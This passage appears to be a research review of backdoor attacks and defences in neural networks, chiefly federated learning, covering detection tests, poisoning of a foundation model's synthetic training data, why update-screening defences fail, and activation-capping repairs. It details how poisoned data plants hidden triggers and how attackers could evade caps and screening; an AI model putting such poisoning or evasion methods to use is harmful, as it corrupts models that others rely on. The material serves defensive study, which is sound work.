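The main difference between PT-RED and MM-BD, which the averages don't show, is how much their detection rates depend on the trigger. PT-RED assumes the trigger is added to the image, and on CIFAR-10 it found at least 93% of the chessboard and single-pixel backdoors but at most 23% of those with a replacement patch. MM-BD found at least 77% for every trigger on CIFAR-10, though it also flagged 13% of the clean networks. MM-BD was weaker on chessboard backdoors in other datasets, finding 73% on GTSRB and, in a separate set of results, 6 out of 10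 on CIFAR-100.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) tested MM-BD on attacks that poisoned only as many images as they needed for a high ASR. For the random patch on CIFAR-10, this was 0.1% of the images, compared with 500 images, or about 1%, in the original experiments. MM-BD detected this patch 82% of the time with nine source classes and 66% with one. It never detected Bpp, an attack that reduces the number of colours in the image, although the ASR was 99.6%. A backdoor can therefore work almost perfectly without giving its target class an outlying margin.

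Their explanation uses the same kind of linear model, in which the target class's weights reflect both its ordinary features and the trigger, while other classes' weights reflect only ordinary features. If the trigger's part is small, or another class has very distinctive features, the target class doesn't stand out. Yang and colleagues therefore penalised inputs that resemble a class's own clean images in a late hidden layer. With ten clean images per class, this raised detection of the single-source patch from 66% to 96%, but detection of Bpp rose only to 36%, with either one or nine source classes. Bpp may be harder to detect because its triggered images activate much the same features as ordinary images of the target class. In the 17th layer, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.63, compared with 0.73 among clean target images. For the random patch, the corresponding figures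 were 0.32 and 0.56.

*Checkerboard (2026)*, whose clean-label attack is unrelated to the chessboard trigger, reports another failure. On CIFAR-10, the target class had a maximum margin of 5.03, within the other classes' range of 4.73 to 5.96, and the p-value was 0.99. This fits the gap in the linear derivation, since a clean-label trigger never has to override a different true label during training. But this explanation can't hold for all clean-label attacks, because Wang and colleagues detected all ten networks with an older clean-label attack when its ASR was 94%, and only one in ten when the ASR was 11%.

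The network's architecture seems to matter too. *ArcGen (2025)* tested MM-BD against ordinary patch backdoors and measured the AUC, the probability that a backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a clean one. On ImageNet, the AUC ranged from 0.94 for one architecture to 0.47 for another, where 0.5 is chance. Wang and colleagues' original results may depend partly on the networks they chose.

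### Is overfitting the cause?

A large margin could instead come from class imbalance. Poisoned images add to the target class's share of the training data, and a network can become overconfident about a class with more training examples. Wang and colleagues tested this by balancing the poisoned training set at 4,000 images per class. The p-value was still 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the extra images did not explain the large margin, at least for that attack.

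They also trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with differential privacy, which caps each training example's effect on an update and adds noise. This should reduce overfitting. The margins of all classes shrank considerably, but MM-BD still detected all five backdoors because the target class still stood out. Limiting the influence of single examples does little against a pattern that hundreds of examples share. The networks also performed poorly, with an ACC of 58% and an ASR of 88%, and the noise was weak because more noise would have broken the backdoor.

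Theory from 2026 gives a more precise account of how a network learns a trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a single neuron with the output

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier, and the squared term responds to a feature u. Training sets β to zero on clean data, but poisoned data makes β nonzero and turns the squared term into a trigger detector. Let π be the poisoned share of the source class and A the trigger's strength relative to the spread of the clean data. For small π, the detector's contribution to the output is proportional to πA⁴, compared with πA² for the trigger's contribution in a purely linear model. On two classes of handwritten digits with π = 1%, the attack success rate was 97% with the squared term and 15% without it.

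This model has the kind of activation that Bi and Li describe. If the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, (u · x)² averages 1 on clean inputs and A² + 1 on triggered ones, so a trigger with A = 5 raises the average to 26. The output doesn't grow in the same way, because for very strong triggers β shrinks as 1/A², which cancels the growth of the squared term. The training loss also penalises any output that goes beyond the label, so the model could hardly produce the outlying margins of *MM-BD*. Seddik and Seddik also fix u in the direction that detects the trigger best. When they trained u instead, its overlap with the trigger reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum.

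A network doesn't give more and more weight to a trigger just because the trigger is strong. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied linear classifiers with many input dimensions and found that, for a squared loss, the learned weight along the trigger follows

h(α) = aα / (b + cα²)

where α is the trigger's strength in training and a, b and c are positive constants. The weight rises, peaks and then falls, because strongly triggered images are so easy to classify that training stops adjusting to them. Even the trigger's full contribution at its training strength, αh(α), levels off at a/c. In a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poisoned data, the ASR for a fixed test trigger also peaked and then declined.

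Flynn and colleagues support the idea that a trigger works better when it is more constant than ordinary features. In their model, the attack works best along the direction in which clean data vary least. Seddik and Seddik's formula for trigger strength, √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where Σ is the covariance of the clean data, implies the same, although they state the opposite in their text.

A trigger can also determine the model's output without displacing the image's other features from the hidden layers. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much information the last hidden layer keeps about its input during training. With a patch trigger, poisoned images quickly formed a separate cluster, which later split into smaller groups that reflected the images' actual content. The layer kept more information about them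 than about clean images. With a trigger blended across the whole image, that information fell almost to zero, which suggests that little but the trigger was left. So the patch, which inflated activations strongly in the 2023 comparison, did not erase the original features. However, these estimates don't measure the size of activations, and a neuron can carry a lot of information at any level of activation.

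### Does the argument survive distillation?

Wang and colleagues assume that every poisoned image has a definite label. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, then keeps falling as the margin grows, so training always favours a larger margin. In distillation, the global model is trained to match the averaged client models' probabilities. If those are 99% for the target class and 1% for the only other class on a triggered image, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, and rises if the margin grows further.

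A modified form of the linear derivation still works. Suppose the client models' averaged logits favour class s over the target class t by m₁ on a clean image, and t over s by m₂ on the same image with the trigger. A linear student that matches both exactly has (w_t − w_s) · v = m₁ + m₂. Matching therefore reproduces the strength of the backdoor in the averaged logits but does not push the student to exceed it.

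This depends on whether the client models respond to the trigger. With two classes and ten clients, if one infected model has a margin of 20 for the target class and the nine clean models each have a margin of −5, the average is −2.5 and the student learns the correct class. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation (2025)* makes the same point about clean teachers, whose outputs pull the student back towards clean behaviour even if the labels are poisoned. But once the global model has the backdoor, the server sends that model to every client, and their averaged outputs may favour the target class in the next round. Repetition would then keep the backdoor from fading while clients train on clean data, but it wouldn't necessarily make the activations larger.

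When a backdoor comes from compromised clients, the server's images normally lack the trigger, so distillation may convey little about it. *Pay Attention to the Triggers (2025)* found that several earlier language-model backdoors did not pass from teacher to student, but *BackWeak (2025)* reports that backdoors with weak triggers transfer reliably. Unlike the students in these studies, a federated global model starts from an average of the client models' parameters, which may already contain the backdoor.

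These are arguments about what distillation should do, and a high ASR in the student would not show whether its activations are abnormal. To test that, one could train the same network on the same poisoned images twice, once with fixed labels and once by distillation. After every round, one would compare each neuron's activations on triggered images with its maximum on clean images.

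## Two routes by which a backdoor reaches the global model

A backdoor from a compromised client has to survive averaging with honest clients' models, while one from the server's synthetic data is in every client's model before the first round. Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, compared the two routes in the kind of system that Bi and Li study. The synthetic data gave the higher attack success rate in every setting they tested.

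### Through a compromised client

A compromised client trains on data that include triggered examples with a false label, and the server averages the resulting parameters with the rest. If ten clients hold equal amounts of data, the new global model is

w + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ₁₀) / 10

where w is the old global model and δᵢ is the change that client i made to it. The attacker's change counts for a tenth. Multiplying it by ten would cancel the division, but the server might notice so large an update. An attacker can also train the poisoned model to stay close to what an honest client would send. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, point out the cost of this: if the attacker goes too far, the backdoor becomes too weak and disappears in the average.

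Even a successful attack may not last, because the honest clients keep training on clean data. The attacker therefore has to keep taking part. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients in each round, a single compromised client takes part in about 5 of 50 rounds, but if there are only 10 clients in total, it takes part in all 50.

### Through the synthetic data

An attacker who uses the synthetic data doesn't need to control any client. It is enough to tamper once with the server's queries to a foundation model (a large pretrained model such as GPT-4), so that some of the generated examples contain the trigger and a false label. The system's normal procedure does the rest:

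1. The server trains an initial model on the synthetic data and sends it to all clients.
2. Each client trains the model on its own clean data and returns the parameters.
3. The server averages the parameters, distils on the same synthetic data and sends out the result. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.

The backdoor enters the model in step 1 and again each time the server carries out step 3.

Li, Wu and Wang train the global model by distillation to match both the clients' averaged outputs, with a weight of 0.8, and the labels, with a weight of 0.2. Suppose a triggered image is falsely labelled as the target class, and the averaged outputs give that class a probability of p. With the usual form of this loss, the loss is lowest when the global model gives the target class a probability of 0.2 + 0.8p. If the clients already have the backdoor, p is close to 1 and distillation preserves the backdoor.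 If they don't, p is close to 0 and the false label raises the probability only to about 0.2, so the global model still predicts the true class.

The server then sends this slightly altered model to the clients and uses their outputs in the next round. If the clients left the model unchanged, the target class's probability would rise to 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59 over the next three rounds, and the target class would win in the fourth round overall. Training on clean data should slow this rise, but the example shows how false labels can gradually spread the backdoor to clients that never process a triggered image.

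### How well each route worked

As in Bi and Li's experiments, the server had 10,000 DALL-E images per dataset to train ResNet-18 networks, and the attacker poisoned 20% of the examples in each non-target class. Li, Wu and Wang also used GPT-4 to generate 10,000 news articles in four categories for DistilBERT, a small language model. The trigger was a patch in images and a fixed, neutral sentence in text. Each experiment ran for 50 rounds.

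They also made the client attack stronger than usual by amplifying the compromised client's updates by 300% and putting triggered data into the server's distillation set, which an attacker who controls only a client could not do. The table gives the ASR in percent when all clients use the same kind of network.

| Data | Cross-device, client route | Cross-device, synthetic data | Cross-silo, client route | Cross-silo, synthetic data |
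|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 3.96 | 96.36 | 40.58 | 93.83 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 8.08 | 93.54 | 29.44 | 92.13 |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 7.28 | 89.58 | 63.87 | 87.31 |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 2.65 | 81.64 | 19.60 | 83.37 |

In the cross-device setting, the client attack had almost no effect on CIFAR-10. With IID data, 3.96% of triggered images received the target label under attack, compared with 3.87% through ordinary mistakes without an attack. The client attack worked best on IID CIFAR-100 in the cross-silo setting, probably because the attacker had a larger share of the average with only five clients. Poisoned synthetic data gave an ASR above 80% in every setting and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

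If the clients use different architectures, the server can average parameters only among clients with the same one, so a client's backdoor can reach clients with other architectures only through distillation. On IID CIFAR-100 in the cross-silo setting, the attack success rate of the client attack fell from 63.87% to 29.29% when the architectures differed, while that of the attack through synthetic data hardly changed (88.13%).

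The comparison favours the synthetic data partly because one attacker controls a single client, while the other can alter the data from which every client's model starts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*, found a much smaller difference for text when there were ten clients. One poisoned client, with no amplification, gave an ASR of 98.5% to 100% on film reviews and news articles, and poisoned synthetic data gave 95.6% to 99.8%. With 100 clients, the client attack reached only about 7% on news articles, compared with 94% to 96% for poisoned synthetic data. On film reviews the client attack still reached about 65%, so a large number of clients is not always enough protection.

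Neither study tested another weakness of synthetic data, which is that the server can inspect them, unlike its clients' private data. Most of the CIFAR-10 images labelled as the target class actually show something else, so a person who looked through a few dozen of them would probably notice.

### Initialisation and distillation

Poisoned initialisation makes the backdoor effective from the start, and poisoned distillation keeps it effective as training continues. Li, Wu and Wang compared the two stages by poisoning only one at a time, using IID CIFAR-10 and ten clients. When they poisoned only distillation, the attack took about 40 rounds to reach an ASR above 80%, a level the full attack had throughout. When they poisoned only initialisation, the ASR started high but fell to about 10% as the clients trained on clean data.

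The 2023 study poisoned only the initial model and had no distillation step, but the backdoor lasted longer. After 50 rounds with 100 clients, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 74% for IID data and 79% for non-IID data. That attack used a tennis ball as the trigger and caused only dogs to be misclassified as cats. Each client did less training per round, and only 15% of the clients took part in each round. Any of these differences could explain why the backdoor faded more slowly, so the decay to 10% may not hold for other systems.

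Two other results are harder to explain. Poisoned distillation alone eventually gave an ASR above 80%, but the strengthened client attack, which also put triggered data into the distillation set, reached only 40.58% in the same setting. Perhaps it added less triggered data, or data with correct labels, but Li, Wu and Wang give no details. They also found that the ASR fell from 85% to 65% when they raised the weight of the labels in distillation above 0.6. One would expect it to rise, since the false labels link the trigger directly to the target class.

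The amount of poisoned data mattered less. The attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 80% once more than 10% of the examples were poisoned, and it stayed above 80% when the clients trained up to 2.5 times as long as the server distilled.

### Why screening updates does not remove the backdoor

Many defences look for suspicious client updates and reduce their influence. In effect, they give each client a weight aᵢ and compute

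w + a₁δ₁ + a₂δ₂ + … + aₙδₙ

If a compromised client sends the backdoor, the backdoor is in one of the updates δᵢ, and giving that update a weight of zero keeps it out. If the backdoor came from the synthetic data, it is already in w. No choice of weights removes w, so the server would keep the backdoor even if it rejected every update. In this case the updates come from honest training on clean data, so there is nothing suspicious about them.

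Li, Wu and Wang tested several such defences. A norm threshold shrinks unusually large updates. Their version of differential privacy does the same and adds random noise. Krum keeps only the client update closest to the others, and SignGuard looks for unusual patterns of positive and negative signs. They also tested pruning, which removes neurons from the finished model. The table shows the percentage ASR in the cross-silo setting after each defence, with the loss of clean accuracy in brackets, in percentage points.

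| Defence | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | CIFAR-100, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.83 | 92.13 | 83.37 |
| Norm threshold | 72.42 (3.14) | 71.13 (0.74) | 45.51 (3.75) |
| Differential privacy | 80.24 (15.28) | 69.27 (18.45) | 43.74 (3.99) |
| Krum | 93.36 (1.72) | 83.70 (44.44) | 79.17 (12.74) |
| SignGuard | 92.77 (0.21) | 89.80 (0.20) | 81.12 (0.19) |
| Pruning | 84.79 (0.56) | 62.98 (0.67) | 64.85 (1.89) |

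SignGuard made almost no difference. Krum did little better, because every model it could choose from had the backdoor. On non-IID data, Krum also sharply reduced accuracy, probably because it selects a single client's model, which was trained on only the few classes that client holds. Differential privacy and Krum reduced accuracy by 15 to 44 points, well over the 10-point limit that Li, Wu and Wang set for all defences.

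Norm thresholds worked better than this account predicts. On non-IID CIFAR-100 they nearly halved the ASR, to 45%, although there should have been no abnormal updates to shrink. An ASR of 45% is still far too high for a usable model. The effect was much weaker in the cross-device setting, where the ASR on IID CIFAR-10 stayed at 95.53%. Li, Wu and Wang do not explain the difference.

The pruning results are weak evidence about pruning in general because Li, Wu and Wang removed a fixed 20% of the neurons, far fewer than *Fine-Pruning* had to remove before the ASR fell sharply. The figures match the pruning results in Bi and Li's comparison, including the identical pair for IID CIFAR-10, so both papers probably report the same runs. If so, the low pruning rate would explain why accuracy fell so little there.

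The defences were somewhat more effective for text. On IID news articles, differential privacy lowered the ASR from 76% to 40% but reduced accuracy by 11.5 points, while pruning lowered the ASR to 38% with almost no loss of accuracy. On non-IID articles, however, pruning lowered the ASR only from 71% to 66%.

### Comparing clients by their activations

Other defences compare what the clients' models do with the same inputs. A model's parameters can be a poor guide to its behaviour. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the parameters but not the function the network computes. In *FedMID*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) trained five networks from the same starting point on the same data in different orders. The networks' parameters drifted further apart, but the relations between their hidden outputs hardly changed.

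Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *FLARE*, proposed comparing the outputs of the last hidden layer. The server keeps about ten clean samples and runs them through every client's model. For each pair of models, it computes the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two sets of points are as distributions. Each model then votes for the half of the models that are closest to it, and a client with cᵢ votes gets the weight

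Sᵢ = exp(cᵢ) / Σₖ exp(cₖ)

A client with five votes fewer than another has about 1/150 of its weight.

In a later journal version of *FLARE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested two backdoor attacks on three image datasets, with one malicious client out of ten. The ASR was between 8% and 92% without a defence, and 0% in all six cases with FLARE. The defence weakened when about 30% of the clients were malicious, which they attribute to chance, because a random selection of clients can have a malicious majority even if the population does not. In their example, the server picks 10 clients from a population of 50, of which 15 are malicious. The probability of picking more than five malicious clients is only 3% in one round, but the probability of doing so at least once in 20 rounds is about 46%.

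FedMID needs no real samples because the server uses random noise as input. For each layer of a client's model, the server records the distance between that layer's outputs for every pair of inputs, then compares these tables across clients. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the distances. The server gives full weight to the half of the clients that look most normal and no weight to the single client that looks least normal. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, this lowered the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 50.9% to 11.8%. A clean model would probably score about 10% in this test, since the results on the other datasets suggest that the test included images that really belong to the target class.

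CrowdGuard uses the clients' real data instead. The server sends all the models to the clients, and each client runs them on its own images. For every image and layer, the client divides how far another client's model has moved from the global model by how far its own model has moved. If the ratio is r, the score is (r − 1)², with a minus sign when r is below 1. A model that has moved 1.2 times as far scores 0.04, and one that has moved three times as far scores 4. The client then uses statistical tests to find models with unusual scores and votes on which to reject, and the server combines the votes.

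Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard correctly classified every model, poisoned or honest, in nearly all their tests, even with 49 malicious clients out of 100. It failed in the first round of training from random parameters, when it accepted every model. In one comparison, the ASR was 80% without a defence and 0% with CrowdGuard, with no loss of accuracy. But that comparison covers only one round, starting from a global model without the backdoor.

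All three methods work without triggered inputs, so the poisoned models must have behaved differently from clean ones on clean images or noise too. This difference may come from how the attackers trained their models rather than from the backdoor itself. But if some of it remains after averaging, the range of activations that a server measures on clean images may differ between a poisoned model and a clean one, which also bears on Bi and Li's argument.

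### Skewed data and secure aggregation

Skewed data make honest clients' activations look suspicious too. With FLARE, the ASR on non-IID data was 1.6% and 5% for the two attacks, but the skew was mild, since every client had at least eight of the ten classes. With FedMID, the ASR on CIFAR-10 rose from 11.8% to 22.0% when Han and colleagues lowered the Dirichlet parameter from 0.5 to 0.25. Bi and Li use 0.1, an even stronger skew. CrowdGuard did best, making no mistakes even when the clients had no classes in common.

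A related method, FedCC, compares the last hidden layer of each client's model with that of the global model and needs no extra data. *PenTiDef* (2026), which proposes a defence for detecting network intrusions, warns that this layer's outputs may be unstable when client data are non-IID. In *FedREDefense*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) see the same weakness more generally in defences that compare clients. They propose judging each update by itself, according to how likely it is to have come from genuine training.

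Secure aggregation rules out FLARE and FedMID, which need to run each client's model separately. In one common version, clients mask their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the sum, so the server can compute the total but not the individual models. This protects the clients, because an update can reveal information about their data. CrowdGuard can still inspect individual models because it does so inside secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. Checking 20 models took about 30 seconds. The method requires enough clients to have such hardware, and Rieger and colleagues don't consider attacks on the enclaves themselves.

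The alternative is to check only the averaged model. BaFFLe, an earlier method, has clients check whether the model's predictions on their data have changed suspiciously, which works with secure aggregation. But in Rieger and colleagues' test, the backdoor still had an ASR of 80% because it hardly affected predictions on clean images. Bi and Li's defence also examines only the global model, but their system is incompatible with ordinary secure aggregation because distillation needs each client's model separately.

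### When every client has the backdoor

FLARE, FedMID and CrowdGuard all assume that most clients are honest and that honest clients have clean models. Poisoned synthetic data make the second assumption false, because they put the backdoor in every client's model even though all the clients are honest.

In FLARE, the distances between models would then reflect only differences in the clients' data, and there would be no clean models for the votes to favour. CrowdGuard's score uses the global model and the client's own model as reference points, and both would have the backdoor. Its ratios would stay close to 1 unless the clients' data differed. FedMID would still exclude one client in every round, since some client always looks least normal. With skewed data, this would probably be an honest client with rare classes. FedREDefense would have no basis for rejecting any update, because every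 update comes from genuine training. BaFFLe compares the global model with earlier versions of itself, and those would have the backdoor too.

This is an inference from how the methods work, since the published tests cover only malicious clients. It also depends on the backdoor being about equally strong in all the models. A client whose clean training had largely removed the backdoor might stand out, but these defences would then flag the cleanest model as suspicious.

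A comparison could still help if the server had a reference model that had never learned from the synthetic data. FedMID's tables of distances would suit this because they don't depend on the order of the neurons. But a model with a different training history would differ from the clients' models in many harmless ways, and the server would have to distinguish those differences from the effect of a backdoor.

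## Capping activations after aggregation

Bi and Li's defence caps activations in the global model after each round's aggregation, without changing its parameters. It doesn't compare clients, so it could work even when all of them have the backdoor.

### One round of the defence

In a capped layer, the server replaces the activations v by

min(v, z)

where z holds a cap for each neuron. Let g_c(x) be the global model's logit for class c on image x, and ḡ_c(x; Z) the same logit with the full set of caps Z in place. In each round, the server does the following:

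1. It averages the clients' models and distils on the synthetic images, as it would without the defence.
2. It applies caps to the last layer of each of the four stages of ResNet-18.
3. It adjusts the caps by gradient descent, for five iterations, to reduce

   H(Z, λ) = Σₓ Σ_c [ḡ_c(x; Z) − g_c(x)]² + λ Σₗ ‖zₗ‖₂

   where x runs over the synthetic images, c over the classes and l over the capped layers.
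4. It checks how much accuracy on the synthetic images the caps have cost. If the loss is below 10 points, it multiplies λ by 1.1, and if the loss is above 10 points, it divides λ by 1.1.
5. It sends the parameters to the clients and keeps the caps.

The squared differences in H penalise any change the caps make to the logits, and the norm ‖zₗ‖₂ penalises high caps. A cap far above the neuron's activations on the synthetic images doesn't affect the logits, so the server can lower it without changing them until it starts to limit ordinary activations. A dormant neuron's cap can fall almost to zero.

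Bi and Li compare the capped model's logits with the uncapped model's because even the uncapped model may classify synthetic images too poorly to meet a fixed accuracy target. The server can still limit how much the caps change the logits.

The weight λ determines how strongly the server pushes the caps down. It starts at 1 and, with one adjustment per round, can grow at most 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117-fold in the 50 rounds of the experiments. Whether that is enough depends on how the server computes the squared differences. As written, H sums them over 10,000 images and 10 classes for CIFAR-10. Dividing H by 100,000 to get an average shows that λ = 1 is equivalent to a weight of 0.00001 on the norm, which would reach only about 0.0012 after 50 increases. By contrast, the method that Bi and Li adapted averages the differences and starts at 0.1. Bi and Li's caps clearly had an effect, so they probably averaged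 too, or summed over small batches.

### Why the clients don't get the caps

A compromised client that knew the caps could train its backdoor to work with activations just below them. Bi and Li therefore keep the caps on the server during training, which makes evasion harder but is weak protection against a determined attacker. The client receives the global model's parameters in each round it joins and has its own images, so it could run the same optimisation and get a fair estimate of the caps.

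Because the caps are kept out of local training and distillation, they also do not affect what the model learns. The backdoor stays in the parameters and continues to spread to the clients. Caps from earlier rounds can give the server a good starting point for the next adjustment, but only the final caps protect the final model. The backdoor still works without the caps, so anyone who uses the final model needs to apply them, as does any client that uses the global model for real predictions before training ends.

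### A numerical example

Suppose the last hidden layer has three neurons, and the network chooses between "ship" and "bird". The ship logit equals the activation of neuron 1, and the bird logit equals half the activation of neuron 2 plus the activation of neuron 3. The activations of neurons 1, 2 and 3 are capped at 5, 2 and 2, respectively. All three images in the table show ships, and the backdoor's target class is "bird".

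| Image | Activations | Ship and bird logits without caps | Ship and bird logits with caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (4, 1, 0.5) | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| With a strong trigger | (4, 1, 9) | 4 and 9.5 | 4 and 2.5 |
| With a moderate trigger | (1.5, 2, 1.9) | 1.5 and 2.9 | 1.5 and 2.9 |

The strong trigger raises neuron 3 to 9, and the network predicts "bird". The cap cuts the 9 to 2, which lowers the bird logit to 2.5 and restores the correct prediction, "ship". This works because the trigger had only outweighed the evidence for "ship", which was still in the layer.

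The moderate trigger lowers neuron 1's activation and raises the other two within their normal range. No activation exceeds its cap, so the caps change nothing and the model still classifies the image as "bird".

Lower caps would help here but would also weaken some correct predictions. With caps of (5, 1, 0.5), the bird logit of the moderately triggered image falls to 1, below the ship logit of 1.5. But the bird logit of a real bird with activations (0.5, 2, 2) also falls, from 3 to 1, and its margin shrinks from 2.5 to 0.5. The network still classifies this bird correctly, but it would misclassify a bird with slightly more ship-like features as a ship. The squared differences in H are meant to prevent this kind of damage.

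### From MM-BM to the federated version

Bi and Li took most of the method from *MM-BD*. In addition to the maximum-margin test, Wang and colleagues proposed a way to repair a backdoored network, which they called MM-BM. Its aim is to find the lowest caps that keep the network accurate:

minimise Σₗ ‖zₗ‖₂, subject to accuracy of at least π on a few clean images

with π set to 95%. Accuracy changes in jumps, as single images switch from right to wrong, so gradient descent can't work with it directly. Wang and colleagues therefore minimise the average squared change in the logits plus λ times the norms, and raise or lower λ after each step depending on whether the accuracy is still high enough. The caps start at about 100, far above normal activations, and come down from there.

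Matching the logits also reduces the number of clean images needed. If the method rewarded correct predictions instead, it could overfit in another way, by continuing to increase the logits of the correct classes on the few images it had. In the main experiments, 20 clean images per class were enough to reduce most backdoors considerably, though not the faint chessboard.

Wang and colleagues gave all neurons in a channel the same cap because their activations should have the same range. For CIFAR-10, they capped the 1st, 5th and 9th convolutional layers of ResNet-18. Not counting shortcut connections, the 5th and 9th are the last layers of the network's first two stages. Bi and Li also chose these two layers, but they left out the first layer and added the last layers of the final two stages, where features are more abstract.

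To see what the caps remove, Wang and colleagues also learned caps from triggered images labelled as the target class. These caps show how much activation the backdoor needs. When the trigger was a patch of random pixels, some channels in the first layer needed considerably higher caps than they did for clean images. This supports the idea that caps learned from clean images cut off activation the backdoor depends on.

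### Penalising margins instead of caps

The norm is a crude measure of how much a cap contributes to a backdoor because it weights all neurons equally, whatever their effect on the output. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of repair methods, also points out that the norm doesn't account for differences in scale between layers. Lowering a cap by 0.1 has little effect in a layer where activations of 20 are common, but it could do real damage where they rarely exceed 0.5. Bi and Li's version has the same weakness because it adds up the norms from four stages.

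In 2023 Wang and colleagues replaced the norm with the quantity that backdoors are supposed to inflate. Their new method, MMAC, minimises

average of [f̄_c(x; Z) − f_c(x)]² + λ · average of max over x′ of [f̄_c(x′; Z) − max over k ≠ c of f̄_k(x′; Z)]

where f and f̄ are the logits without and with caps. The first average is over the clean images and the classes. The second is over the classes and several searches per class. Each search looks for an image x′ in the same way as the maximum-margin test, but in the capped network. The method alternates between these searches and adjusting the caps.

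In the three-neuron example, if an input can set the neurons independently, the largest margin under caps of (5, 2, 2) is 5 for "ship" and 0.5 · 2 + 2 = 3 for "bird". Lowering the cap on neuron 1 or neuron 3 by a small amount reduces the sum of these margins by the same amount, so MMAC pushes equally hard on both. The norm penalty instead pushes on each cap in proportion to its size, so it pushes only 40% as hard on neuron 3, which the strong trigger uses, as on neuron 1, which the network needs to recognise ships.

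The repeated searches make MMAC slow. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, MM-BM took about 25 seconds and MMAC about 274. Over 50 federated rounds, running MM-BM once per round would take about 21 minutes, and running MMAC would take nearly four hours. Bi and Li stress that a federated defence has to be fast, which may be why they kept the norm even though MMAC was already available. The server could also use the norm during training and run MMAC once at the end, since only the final caps matter.

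| | MM-BM | MMAC | Bi and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images used for CIFAR-10 | 20 clean ones per class | 50 clean ones per class | 1,000 synthetic ones per class |
| Penalty | norm of the caps | largest margin of each class | norm of the caps |
| Limit on lost accuracy | at least 95% correct on the clean images | at least 95% correct on the clean images | at most 10 points lost on the synthetic images |
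| When it runs | once, after training | once, after training | in every round |

### Comparing the capped and uncapped networks

Caps also affect clean images, and a cautious user might prefer to apply them only when necessary. MMDF, an extension of MMAC, runs each image through both versions of the network. If c* is the class that the uncapped network predicts, the test statistic is

S = (margin of c* without caps) − (margin of c* with caps)

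Caps should hardly change the margin of a clean image but greatly reduce the margin that a trigger produces. In the example, the strong trigger gives "bird" a margin of 5.5 without caps and −1.5 with them, so S = 7. For the clean ship, S = 0.

The defender calculates S for the clean images, fits a bell curve to the results and flags any new image whose S is so high that the curve gives less than a 0.5% chance of a higher value. Unflagged images keep the uncapped network's prediction, so most clean images are classified as if there were no caps. For flagged images, the user can either refuse to make a prediction or take the capped network's best class other than c*. Excluding c* lets MMDF correctly classify some images that MMAC alone gets wrong because the caps shrink the target class's margin but still leave it with the highest logit.

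MMDF cannot detect triggers that the caps don't affect. The moderate trigger in the example has a margin of 1.4 with or without caps, so S = 0, the same as for a clean image.

Bi and Li don't use this comparison. Adding it after training would take little computation, but the server would have to fit the bell curve to synthetic images. Any triggered images among them would have large values of S, which would widen the curve and make real triggers stand out less.

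### When the synthetic images contain the trigger

A more basic problem arises when the server learns the caps from poisoned images, because H penalises all changes to the logits, including those that correct a triggered image. In the example, the cap on neuron 3 lowers the strongly triggered image's bird logit from 9.5 to 2.5, which adds 7² = 49 to the sum.

In Bi and Li's attack, 18% of the synthetic images for CIFAR-10 have the trigger. Suppose they all raise neuron 3 to 9, clean images never raise it above 2, and the server sets only this neuron's cap, z. While z is between 2 and 9, the server minimises an average of

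0.18 (9 − z)² + λz

per image. The minimum is at z = 9 − λ/0.36, so λ must reach about 2.5 before the cap comes down to 2. At a factor of 1.1 per round, that takes ten rounds. Without triggered images, any positive λ would be enough, because caps above 2 would have no effect on the logits.

The rule for adjusting λ could also weaken the defence. If the server measures accuracy with the labels it has for the synthetic images, a triggered image counts as correct when the model predicts the target class. Caps that removed the backdoor completely would then appear to lower accuracy by up to 18 points. That is more than the permitted 10, so the server would reduce λ and loosen the caps.

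When the backdoor comes from compromised clients, the synthetic images are clean, so the conflict should disappear and the caps should work better. But Bi and Li report lower attack success rates with the caps when the synthetic data is poisoned than when clients are compromised. Either the conflict is weaker in a real network than in this example, or something else makes the client backdoors harder to cap.

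A server could reduce the problem by discarding suspicious images before it learns the caps. *PAD-FT* (2024) does something similar outside federated learning. It learns the same kind of min(a, z) caps from a part of the poisoned training set that it has first tried to purify, so the defender needs no extra clean data.

### Activation functions other than ReLU

Upper caps are enough for a ReLU because its output never falls below 0. Other functions can also produce large negative values, which an upper cap doesn't limit. The LeakyReLU, for example, multiplies negative inputs by a small number such as 0.1 instead of setting them to zero. An input of −90 then gives an activation of −9, which adds 9 to the target class's logit if that class has a weight of −1 for the neuron.

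Wang and colleagues tested this in the 2023 paper with a ResNet-18 in which they replaced every ReLU with a LeakyReLU. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger and found that triggered images produced unusually large positive and negative activations in the first layer. MMAC, with lower and upper caps, reduced the ASR from 99.98% to 4.77%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.96% to 87.16%. MMDF reduced the ASR to 0.01% and kept clean accuracy at 90.07%.

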